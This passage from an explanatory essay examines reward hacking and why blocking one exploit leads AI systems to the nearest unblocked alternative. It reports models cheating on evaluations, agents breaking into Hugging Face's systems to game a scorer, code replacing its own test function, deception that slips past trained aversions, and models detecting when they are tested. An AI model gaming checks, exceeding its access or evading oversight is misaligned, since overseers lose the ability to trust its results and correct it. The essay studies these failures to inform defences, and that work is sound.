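METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and the last is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every usable attempt at them. That would fit with the model cheating more on harder tasks, but METR's summary does not include cheating rates for short tasks for comparison.

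The three ways of scoring cheating attempts measure different things. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, measures how often the model completes the task honestly. This may understate its ability, since a model that cheats might also have managed the honest work, as o3 did with the log file. Undetected cheating would have the opposite effect. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model obtains a passing score. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves only the tasks on which the model did not cheat, which may not be typical.

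GPT-5.6 Sol may be able to pass a test reliably without being able to do the work the test is meant to measure. A company that needs working software should care about the figure for honest work, 11.3 hours, though Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this is only about level with Claude Opus 4.6. Someone making an inability argument needs to know more than that figure, because a low score for honest work does not rule out other skills, such as finding a grader's hidden files. METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on any of the three figures.

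### The motive in the Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

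Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent several days trying to make the scorer accept such cheats. On this account, the agents broke in to get the score, and they no longer treated the assigned tasks as the only way to get it.

It is less clear that they cheated because the tasks were too hard. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes the tasks as impossible in the form the agents received them. If so, the case resembles *ImpossibleBench* on a much larger scale, with agents looking for a way round the problem instead of reporting it. But this does not show that the same agents would have worked honestly on tasks they could do. The motive is also inferred from the agents' own records, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that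 the investigators found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

### Other explanations

Some apparent hacking may come from prompts that invite it. The best-known early examples involved chess. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported that reasoning models including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 gamed a chess test that gave them access to the game's code. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe. Models playing against a program that plays perfectly and so cannot lose most often edited the file that recorded the board. When the prompt asked them only not to lose, many quit the game.

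A later chess prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask the agents to show their ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply. The original wording may have suggested that using a chess program was acceptable. It also set a standard that a language model could hardly meet by honest play, so the change may have both clarified the rules and made the task look easier.

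Pressure in the prompt seems to matter less. Roth and colleagues told some models that another model would replace them if they lost, but this had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under the greater pressure.

Unclear instructions are a stronger explanation, but they don't account for all of the hacking. In Roth and colleagues' games, the prompt gave the model access to the user's files and did not forbid it to read any of them, so a model might reasonably think that opening the solution file was part of the game, though it counted as a hack. Explicit rules against hacking lowered the rate in all five models but did not eliminate it, and a model forbidden to use one hack may just use another. Ambiguity also cannot explain why Claude Opus 5 opened a file just after writing that it should not.

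Training may also reward persistence in general. *The Troy Moment* (2026) treats persistence as a central precursor of reward hacking, because a system that keeps optimising after it has run out of legitimate routes is in effect searching for a loophole. This describes how substitution happens more than it offers a rival explanation. If it is right, giving models permission to stop should reduce hacking, and it did for GPT-5 and o3. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more mixed results. When they told models to skip a task whose instructions were missing, the rate of invented answers fell to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for the other models, but a similar option helped much less with flawed coding tests.

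It is hard to estimate how common reward hacking is in ordinary use, because striking cases get more attention than dull ones and researchers often plant the opportunities they study. In *CheatBench*, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work task but in only 2 per cent of board games, so a report on either category alone would be badly misleading. METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Such selection is less of a problem for Thaman's comparison, which uses the same models and shortcuts at both levels of difficulty.

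### Whether this is power-seeking

Most of these hacks, such as copying an answer or editing a test, raise one score but give the model no power beyond the task. METR also distinguishes cheating from more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking, and regards GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open cheating as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would notice them. It adds that if later models misbehave much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

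The Hugging Face incident comes closer, because access to another company's systems could serve many goals. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot". A reader of that essay suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task and found communication, concealment and influence over the evaluator useful for it.

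The two views are compatible. If METR is right about the motive, the agents sought access because it could help them get a score, which is the kind of instrumental goal that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Agents with a broader drive for power would have kept gathering access after they had enough to get the score, or sought it across many unrelated tasks.

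## What happens when a route is closed on purpose

When people catch a system hacking its score, they usually try to close the route it took. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes changing what earns a reward from repairing the environment so that the trick no longer works. If the ledger agent copies its answers from the grader's files, for instance, the database owner can deduct points for copying or move the files out of reach. Either way, the agent then picks the plan that now ranks highest, which the owner hopes is an honest one.

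### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment, explains why blocking a bad plan often fails to prevent similar ones. Suppose a system picks whichever plan scores highest on a utility function. Its top-scoring plan, X, turns out to be bad, so people subtract a penalty from the score of any plan they recognise as X. Whatever made X score well probably makes similar plans score well too, so the new top-scoring plan is likely to be the one most like X that the penalty doesn't cover.

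In this invented example, X is worth 10 to the system, a nearly identical plan X′ is worth 9.8, and the plan people intended is worth 6. The penalty is 100.

| Plan | No penalty | Penalty on X | Penalty on X and X′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (bad) | 10 | −90 | −90 |
| X′ (nearly the same) | 9.8 | 9.8 | −90.2 |
| Intended plan | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The system chooses the intended plan only when the penalty covers both bad plans. Increasing the penalty on X alone does not help. At 0.1, the system still chooses X. Above 0.2, it switches to X′, and even a penalty of a million has no further effect because X′ never incurs it. If people would rate X at −50 and X′ at −49, the first patch improves the outcome by one point.

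The first patch may still appear to work. If the system has not yet found X′, it switches to the intended plan, and the problem returns only when a better search finds X′. Arbital illustrates this with a system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. With more computing power, it finds the option of giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine, and then a new drug that is not on any list. They forbid it to drug anyone, so it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more patch, it goes back to taking out the rubbish. By the time it finds the option of altering people's brains directly, it has become too capable for anyone to edit if it resists.

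It would be simpler to tell the system not to do anything bad, but the system would need the right concept of "bad". Arbital compares this with "poisonous", a single word that refers to an extremely complicated set of molecules. A chemist's program could not learn the boundary of that set from a few labelled examples. Language models have since learned a good deal about what people mean by such words, so a prohibition in plain English covers more than a list of banned drugs does. The prohibition still has to cover the unusual cases that a strong search is likely to find.

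### When patches run out and when they don't

According to Arbital, the problem is likely to recur when three conditions hold. One is that the system searches for plans by their results, or runs some other search that can find X′ for the same reason it found X. The van with its fixed list of turns does not meet this condition.

The domain must also be too rich for people to check everything near X. In noughts and crosses, people can check every square. Suppose a program dislikes playing in the centre. The centre lies on four of the game's eight winning lines, a corner on three and an edge square on two, so no other square is equivalent to the centre, and anyone can confirm this by checking all nine. Banning one corner would be useless because the other three are equivalent to it, but people would quickly notice this and ban them too. Nobody can check all the chemicals, machines and contracts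 that would have much the same effect as giving someone heroin.

Finally, people must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its idea of a good result. Without a reliable way to judge moves, the patching would never end. If an early program kept moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board for some odd reason, and its programmers forbade that, it might move the queen to the left-hand edge for the same reason.

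As a remedy, Arbital proposes listing the plans and kinds of result that are allowed instead of those that are banned. In the example with numbers, people who allow only the plan worth 6 do not need to know that X′ exists. However, they lose any good plan they failed to list. A ledger agent that may only use an approved transcription agency cannot ask the archivist for a typed index, even if one exists. The descriptions on the list also have to be narrow, because "hire a transcriber" would allow the agent to hire one who steals the pages.

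### Whether anyone would build such a system

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, accepted most of this argument in a comment on the article, but he took it as a reason to reject every design that maximises some explicit quantity minus improvised penalties for bad solutions. He thought such a system was so plainly doomed that sensible people would not build it. He suggested that researchers who say the nearest unblocked strategy is not a real problem may mean that advanced systems will not pursue explicitly represented goals at all.

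Yudkowsky replied that the disagreement might come down to whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options, which he thought they would. Christiano had proposed "approval agents", which choose the actions a person would approve of most, and Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to be maximisers once someone worked out the design in detail. An agent that searches for the most highly approved action can find one that wins approval for bad reasons, and penalising that action still leaves similar ones available.

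Later practice gives some support to both Arbital and Christiano. Developers train language models on a learned score, then subtract penalties when the model exploits it. This has the same form as Arbital's story, though developers do not literally write down a utility function for happiness and patch it. Christiano's prediction was about designs for very advanced systems, so patching a training score today does not refute it. But the practice makes it harder to assume that people will avoid this pattern because it looks unpromising.

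### The same argument about thoughts

A penalty can also apply to a way of thinking. Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) responds to researchers who hoped to train AI systems simply not to deceive. He grants that such training could work at first, with the system learning to drop any line of thought that looks like the start of a deception.

If deceiving its operators would help the system with its task, training it to avoid certain thoughts does not change that. The system also learns general skills, such as simplifying a problem, looking at it from another angle, or investigating why work has stalled. None of these skills is deceptive, and all of them are useful, so developers cannot train them away without badly weakening the system. But the system can use these skills to find and exploit whatever would help, and some new combination of them may lead to a plan that has the benefits of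 deception without involving any thought the system has learned to avoid.

Here the trained aversion plays the role of P, and the new combination is X′. For example, a system might decide that a job is too hard for it and write another program to do the work. Leaving its own aversion to deception out of that program is not a deceptive act, so the aversion doesn't prevent it, and the new program may deceive. Soares concludes that good behaviour in a young system is weak evidence about how a more capable one will behave, because the more capable system has more ways to combine what it knows.

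He sees two possible solutions. Developers could ensure that deception would never serve the system's goals, so that it could reason freely about whether to deceive and always conclude that deception wouldn't help. Or they could ensure that its skills never combine to produce deception, which he thinks would require a much deeper understanding of its reasoning than anyone has.

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, raised two objections to a draft. He thought that people who want honest systems mostly plan to train them to report their own reasoning faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Soares answered that he had met researchers at large companies who proposed only the penalty, and that training for faithful reports could fail in a similar way. Xu also asked why the nearest unblocked strategy in Soares's illustrative story was so elaborate, when something more mundane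 would do. Soares called this a fair question and left it open. The answer affects how worrying such substitutes are, because developers would be more likely to recognise a mundane one.

A more basic reply is that the system may come to endorse the aversion. Soares's system has one goal and a set of reflexes that interfere with it. If the system also wanted to be honest, it would use the same general skills to look for subtle ways its plans might mislead someone, and it would change those plans. An agent can hold both aims stably. Suppose it divides its effort between a share t for the task and a share h for honesty, with t + h = 1, and maximises log t + log h. Its best choice is to give half to each. As h approaches zero, log h falls without limit, so no success at the task can make up for abandoning honesty entirely.

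The formula shows that such an agent is possible, but not how training would produce one. A system that is punished whenever someone detects a deception may learn only to avoid getting caught. Punishment could also discourage it from checking whether a plan is deceptive, if checking comes to resemble a punished thought. "Finish this task" is also a more definite target than "do not mislead anyone", which covers countless kinds of behaviour, so crude training may teach the first without the second. These are reasons to doubt that penalties alone will produce such an agent, but they do not rule out other methods, such as rewarding a system for volunteering what its operators would want to know.

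### Hide-and-seek

The best-known early demonstration of agents getting round closed routes is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019), in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to shut themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the walls, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the search began. The seekers then learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulation let agents move a box while standing on it. In the last reported stage, the hiders locked the boxes as well.

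The agents went through six strategies and counter-strategies, some of which the researchers had not known their environment allowed. But this took hundreds of millions of games. Training found the new routes by rewarding whatever happened to work, so no seeker needed to work them out during a game. The case is good evidence that sustained optimisation of a score will find the next open route, but it is little evidence of how quickly a planner would find it.

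### Penalties that work

Penalties on language models have worked best where they covered every version of a hack. In *Steering RL Training* (Wong, 2025), a small Qwen model was trained to solve programming problems, and a test function graded its answers. One flaw in the set-up let the model's code replace this function with its own. The model almost never tried this before training. Afterwards, it successfully replaced the function, without solving the problem, in about 79 per cent of the evaluation problems. Some of the replacement functions did nothing, some checked only the cases the model could already pass, and some printed the results without checking them.

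Wong then subtracted a penalty, equal to the reward for a correct answer, whenever the model hacked. The hacking rate fell to about zero, and the model became slightly better at honest programming than one trained without the flaw. The penalty worked because it applied to any solution that passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones, however the model had written its function, so the model could not avoid it by switching to a similar hack.

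Discarding the hacks, so that the model learned nothing from them, worked a little less well. Hacking rose to 0.9 per cent, and attempts to replace the test function increased. Leaving a route unrewarded does not fully close it, because behaviour close to the hack can still earn rewards.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar result in a test with one honest and one dishonest way to score. When the researchers penalised the hacks they detected, honest performance recovered and kept improving throughout training. Filtering the hacks out of the model's earlier training examples also kept hacking near zero. But in both experiments, the researchers knew exactly which answers were hacks, which developers often don't, and the model had no other hack available.

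Written prohibitions are a weaker way to close a route. Strict instructions reduced cheating on impossible coding tasks but did not end it. In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-horizon model (one that works on a task for an extended time) acting against its instructions.

### Whether the behaviour moves

To see whether behaviour shifts, researchers have to measure something other than what they penalised. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) does this for the length penalty, one of the most common corrections in language-model training. Developers use it because reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answers people prefer, tend to favour long answers. The researchers trained a small Llama model to maximise R − λn/100, where R is the reward model's score, n is the length of the answer in tokens, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

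As intended, the penalty reduced average length, from 204 tokens to 170, and scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, did not change significantly.

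Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. Shorter answers leave out hedges, and reward models tend to score an unhedged answer as confident. The fall in accuracy is large, but the rise in confidence is small and may have a simpler cause. A model optimised only for brevity would drop hedges because they use tokens. There would be stronger evidence of a substitute if the model also became more confident where this saved no words.

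Their mathematical result does not depend on that interpretation. The usual correction takes a feature φ, such as length, estimates how strongly the reward depends on it, and subtracts that part:

R′ = R − gφ

Researchers estimate g on a fixed set of answers, and on that set the corrected reward no longer depends on φ in the way they measured. The trained model then produces different answers, for which g may be wrong and other features may matter more. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases in which every measurement on the fixed set is identical. In the first, the correction succeeds cleanly. In the second, it improves the answers but also shifts some behaviour to a different bias. In the third, it shifts the bias and makes the answers worse, and in the fourth it overcorrects. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using the fixed set, even if they know the true quality of every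 answer in it. They can do so by measuring the quality of the trained model's own answers and checking those answers for several biases at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to establish a clean success.

Closing one route can also reduce the use of others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activity, and cut the reward for any answer it flagged. They trained the classifier on one kind of hack at a time, then measured three kinds.

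| Defence trained on | Sycophancy (%) | Length (tokens) | Gaming of code tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Length | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Code gaming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |

Every defence reduced sycophancy, length and code gaming. The benefit spread most between sycophancy and length. It spread much less to or from code gaming, which also produced different internal activity in the reward model. Hacking spread in a similar way. When a model was trained to exploit code tests, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, though nothing had rewarded it for flattery. If a model learns a general habit of exploiting its scorer, suppressing that habit in one task could weaken it in others.

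The two studies used different kinds of P. A length penalty applies to a single visible feature and leaves the reward for everything else unchanged. The classifier responded to something several hacks have in common, so it also covered some similar hacks. But Beigi and colleagues report on three hacks in this comparison, and stated confidence was not one of them, so their models could have shifted in a direction that nobody measured.

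### Patching the same rules many times

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to Arbital's story. They turned 32 real sets of rules into simulations, leaving out amendments that regulators had later made to close loopholes. A language model proposed plans, and a simulator scored the results. Each time the model successfully exploited a loophole, it then had to obey a new written patch. One set of rules covered airline tickets. A journey with a change of planes can cost less than a ticket to the city where the change takes place, so the model proposed booking the longer journey, taking only hand luggage and skipping the last flight.

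The trained model found loopholes corresponding to about 61 per cent of the real amendments. The same model, shown its growing list of patches but not retrained, reached about 43 per cent. Patches alone had a limited effect, and most of the model's persistence in finding loopholes came from training that kept rewarding new successes.

Liu and colleagues continued five of the simulations for 100 rounds. New loopholes kept appearing until the end, although most of the best scores came early. Some later plans kept the old mechanism but reworded it to fit the latest patch. This happened because many of the patches, which a language model had also written, banned the visible form of an exploit without removing what made it worth using.

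The researchers also multiplied the penalties already in the scoring rules by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. This is what we would expect from the numerical example, because increasing a penalty doesn't change the score of a plan that never triggers it.

The experiment tested the patches more severely than ordinary life would. A plan that broke a patch got no reward, while one that obeyed every patch got between 0.5 and 1.5, or between 1 and 2 if it also beat the previous best score. The training therefore directly rewarded finding the next unblocked plan. A language model also did the simulating and judging. The results show that patching may never end under this kind of pressure, but not how often a real company or taxpayer would bother to keep looking.

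### Terrorists and burglars

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but assassinations rose, as did other kinds of hostage-taking. Strengthening American embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations. Much else changed in those two decades, so the detectors may not fully explain the fall in hijackings or the rise in other attacks, but the pattern fits groups that wanted hostages or publicity and had several ways to get them.

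Ordinary crime moves less than this would suggest. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder in a particular setting, such as better locks, lighting or cameras. Crime appeared to move elsewhere in 26 per cent of the observations. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or forms that the measure did not target. Where the studies allowed a comparison, less crime usually moved than was prevented.

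These figures show how often evaluators saw displacement, and evaluators tend to look in the next few streets, so they would miss a burglar who switched to online fraud. Still, hidden displacement would have to be very large to cancel the reductions, and crime sometimes fell nearby too, which is hard to explain if every offender takes the next-best target.

### What decides whether an activity moves or shrinks

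When a bad plan is blocked, an optimiser moves to another if the best one left is still worth more than its best acceptable option, after subtracting the effort of finding it and switching to it. For the score-seeking ledger agent that cannot read, making up rows is worth 78 and paying a transcriber is worth 70. Suppose the owner improves the grader so that invented rows always fail, but the agent could still copy plausible rows from another ledger, which would be worth 75. The agent copies them if it has already found this plan, but if finding it would take effort equivalent to 8, copying is worth only 67 and the agent pays the transcriber.

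The owner could also leave the grader alone and make honest work more attractive. If the transcriber's fee fell from 20 to 10, paying it would be worth 80, more than either kind of cheating. Unlike a ban, giving models a recognised way to ask for help does not require anyone to list the hacks.

The same comparison helps explain why terrorists and burglars respond differently when a route is closed. A group committed to a political campaign gains little from doing nothing, so it will accept a harder or riskier substitute. Someone who steals because a window is open may decide that no other theft is worth the trouble once the window is shut. A model under continued training is more like the committed group, because every round rewards whatever still works. Search also gets easier as systems become more capable, so a patch that worked because X′ was hard to find may stop working.

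How much a closure covers also matters. Wong's penalty covered every version of one hack, Beigi and colleagues' classifier covered part of several hacks, and the length penalty covered one feature. A closure can deter more than it covers if people misjudge its extent. A burglar who knows that some streets have new cameras, but not which, may avoid the whole district. A system that can read the rules, or test them easily, is less likely to make that mistake.

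Closing a route can still reduce harm when some of the activity moves elsewhere. If half of the activity moves to a substitute that does half as much harm, and the rest stops, three quarters of the harm is gone. If all of it moves to something worse, the closure has increased the harm. People can tell these outcomes apart only by measuring the substitutes too, so they need some idea of where the activity might go.

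## Why the substitute is hard to foresee

After closing one of the ledger agent's shortcuts, the database owner needs to know what the agent will try next. If the agent is better than the owner at finding shortcuts, the owner will often guess wrong. But the owner may still have good reason to expect that the agent will find another one.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

A chess player facing a much stronger opponent expects to lose but can't say how. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, to explain why. Anyone who could always tell where Deep Blue would move could make the same moves and play just as well. The idea is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When he tried to write about a person with amplified intelligence, his editor told him that nobody could write that story.

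Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help when they built a program that played better than they did. They still knew that it would try to win. They could also predict some of its moves, since even a beginner can name Deep Blue's reply when only one move is legal.

Arbital makes the idea more precise with RandomBlue, an imaginary chess opponent that picks each move at random using the probabilities you give to Deep Blue's possible moves. If there are 20 legal moves and you know nothing else, you can give each one 5 per cent. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

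If Deep Blue makes a move you thought improbable, it has probably found a better move than the one you expected, so your prospects get worse, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your expectation about the result therefore depends on how the opponent chooses its moves, as well as on how likely you think each move is.

### Outcome, means and route

An observer can try to predict whether a system will reach its goal, what kind of means it will use, or the exact route it will take. Each prediction requires different knowledge.

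| Prediction | Example | What the observer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The ledger's entries will reach the database | The agent's goal, and how its abilities compare with the obstacles |
| Kind of means | The agent will use money or someone else's skill | Which resources help on many of the available routes |
| Exact route | The agent will hire a particular transcriber for 20 | The agent's options and how it values each one |

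The outcome is easiest to predict when the system is far stronger than the task requires. Deep Blue beats a novice whichever good opening it chooses. The ledger agent has a smaller margin, so its chance of success depends more on its strategy. If it cannot read, paying a transcriber works 90 per cent of the time and asking the archivist for an index works 60 per cent of the time. An observer who doesn't know the transcriber's price can't tell which the agent will choose, so the forecast of the outcome is uncertain too.

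We can sometimes predict what kind of means an optimiser will use without knowing its goal. In a thought experiment on Arbital, we find a huge alien machine. We might recognise its metal pipes and superconducting cables as good ways to hold a shape and carry power without knowing what the machine was for. Such predictions are necessarily loose. One reason, which Tarsney proved, is that no complete ranking of positions by power can also predict what agents with random goals will choose.

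An observer can make an exact prediction in a small, closed domain such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play, or when one route is clearly ahead and the observer knows about it. For the agent that cannot read, paying is worth 70 and asking is worth 58. An observer who estimates each value to within 5 points will correctly predict that the agent will pay, unless they have missed a better route.

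### Plans that depend on unknown facts

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls a system cognitively uncontainable for an observer who cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind, and so cannot sharply predict what it can and cannot do. Whether a system is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

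Arbital's version of the article notes that even a system less clever than the observer can be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to think about. This fits many stories about programs that surprised their designers.

In the strong form of uncontainability, the system's plan depends on facts the observer does not know, so seeing the plan in advance does not help. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces. But they could study a drawing of an air conditioner and see no reason why it would work, because they would not know the physics behind it.

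Yudkowsky's 2022 list of arguments, *AGI Ruin*, applies this to attempts to confine an advanced system. People understand their own minds poorly, as optical illusions and hypnosis suggest, so a system might influence its operators in ways they would not recognise even if they saw the plan. Our ignorance means we cannot rule out such methods, but it does not show that any exist or that a particular system could find them.

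Engineering solutions can depend on unfamiliar facts. In an experiment by Adrian Thompson, a search program designed an electronic circuit to tell two signal frequencies apart. The finished circuit worked, but it performed worse when Thompson disabled components that were not connected to the main circuit. The search had apparently used a subtle electromagnetic interaction between parts, which a human designer was unlikely to consider. An engineer checking the diagram beforehand could easily have dismissed those components as useless.

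Most of the substitutes that researchers have recorded are much easier to understand. It takes no new science to see why an agent would copy a grader's answers or hire a person to solve a puzzle. *Strong uncontainability*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the property it describes cannot hold in every domain, because no system can surprise us with a winning strategy in a formal game of noughts and crosses.

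### How many plans a reviewer would have to check

An agent's exact route is hard to predict because there are so many possible plans. An agent that can take any of 10 actions at each of 8 steps has 10⁸, or 100 million, possible sequences, so a reviewer who checks 1,000 of them has seen 0.001 per cent.

The count of 100 million sequences overstates the problem, because most of them are useless. The ledger agent gains nothing by downloading the same scans eight times. Many others are equivalent, since it rarely matters whether the agent checks the library catalogue before or after writing to the archivist. If order never mattered, there would be only 24,310 combinations of actions, and 1,000 checks would cover about 4 per cent of them. Reviewers can also eliminate 10 million sequences at once if they can show that no workable plan starts with a particular action.

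The count is too low in another respect, because it treats "send a message" as a single action. The agent can write many different messages, and whether the archivist helps may depend on the wording.

The share of plans checked is also a poor measure of safety, because safety depends on whether reviewers have checked the plan the agent will rank highest. Reviewers who check 99 per cent of the workable plans may still miss that one, especially if they mostly check plans they would have thought of themselves.

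### Searches that surprised their designers

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes, including Thompson's circuit, about programs that imitate evolution. These programs copy candidate designs with random changes, keep the ones that score best, and repeat. In some cases, the machine lacked a capability it seemed to need.

One team wanted a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. One would naturally expect that the arm could only push the box around, but the search found a way to strike the box so that the box forced the fingers open and became wedged between them. The arm could then carry it.

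In another experiment, a fault in a simulator disabled a robot arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards distant targets. The search took five times as long as before but found another way to turn. The arm moved its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and the inertia swung the whole robot round.

Cully and colleagues were similarly surprised when they mapped the possible gaits of their six-legged robot. They included a category for gaits in which no foot touches the ground, but assumed it would stay empty. The program filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

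Charles Ofria tried to stop the copying rate of self-copying digital organisms from improving, but they twice evolved ways around his restrictions. He first tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves whenever they received the test's inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms began performing the tasks that sped up copying at random, only part of the time, which let them sometimes pass the test and benefit later. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

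These cases show that surprising substitutes occur, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions. Nobody counted the experiments that went as expected. The 90 surprises could have come from 900 experiments, a rate of one in ten, or from 90,000, a rate of one in a thousand. A collection gathered this way cannot support Lehman and colleagues' claim that the variety of their anecdotes highlights how common such surprises are.

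People also differ in what surprises them. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes many of these results look more obvious than they were. But some of the evolved solutions resembled familiar ones. One simulated creature crawled like an inchworm, using opposing sets of muscles, which a biologist might well have suggested in advance.

### Behaviour that people predicted

Researchers have sometimes predicted a general kind of behaviour years ahead. If METR is right about the motive, the Hugging Face break-in fits Omohundro's 2007 argument about resources. However, Omohundro did not predict the target or the method.

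*AGI Ruin* predicted that systems would at some point change their outward behaviour to seem better aligned than they were. A system could do this only if it could tell when people were testing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of ordinary conversations. One condition for the predicted behaviour is therefore in place, though this does not show that the model was deceiving anyone. Ofria's organisms had shown a simple version of the pattern long before the prediction, without any understanding of what a test was.

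Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also made forecasts they could check. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Before GPT-5.4 was released, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003 per cent or more. They found none after its release. This was a fairly safe prediction, because they knew of only one significant new kind in the series of GPT-5 releases they studied.

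In "calculator hacking", a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later showed that their method would have revealed it before release. But they forecast that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the real one.

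The method correctly predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time for known kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. But over all 20 categories, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI forecasters could predict which of 16 named bad behaviours, such as sycophancy and reward hacking, a model would pick up from a given set of training data. The score was the chance that a forecaster would rate a case where the behaviour emerged as riskier than one where it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A more structured method, which combined a close reading of the data with the behaviour's past frequency and the model's existing tendencies, scored 0.80. Chen and colleagues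 leave predicting failures that nobody has named to future work.

Human researchers also often failed to predict the results of six AI safety experiments in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026). But none of these three studies compared experts' predictions of a model's strategy with the strategy it then used, which would be the most direct measure of how hard substitutes are to foresee.

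### Estimating what nobody has seen

Even if people cannot name a new strategy, they can estimate how likely one is to appear. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to do this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next run uses a new strategy ≈ N₁/N

where N is the number of runs so far and N₁ is the number of strategies that have appeared exactly once. If 12 strategies appear exactly once in 200 runs, the estimate is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

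The reasoning is that 12 of the 200 runs used a strategy that none of the other 199 used. Each of those 12 would have looked new to someone who had seen all the others, so the next run should have about a 12 in 200 chance of looking new.

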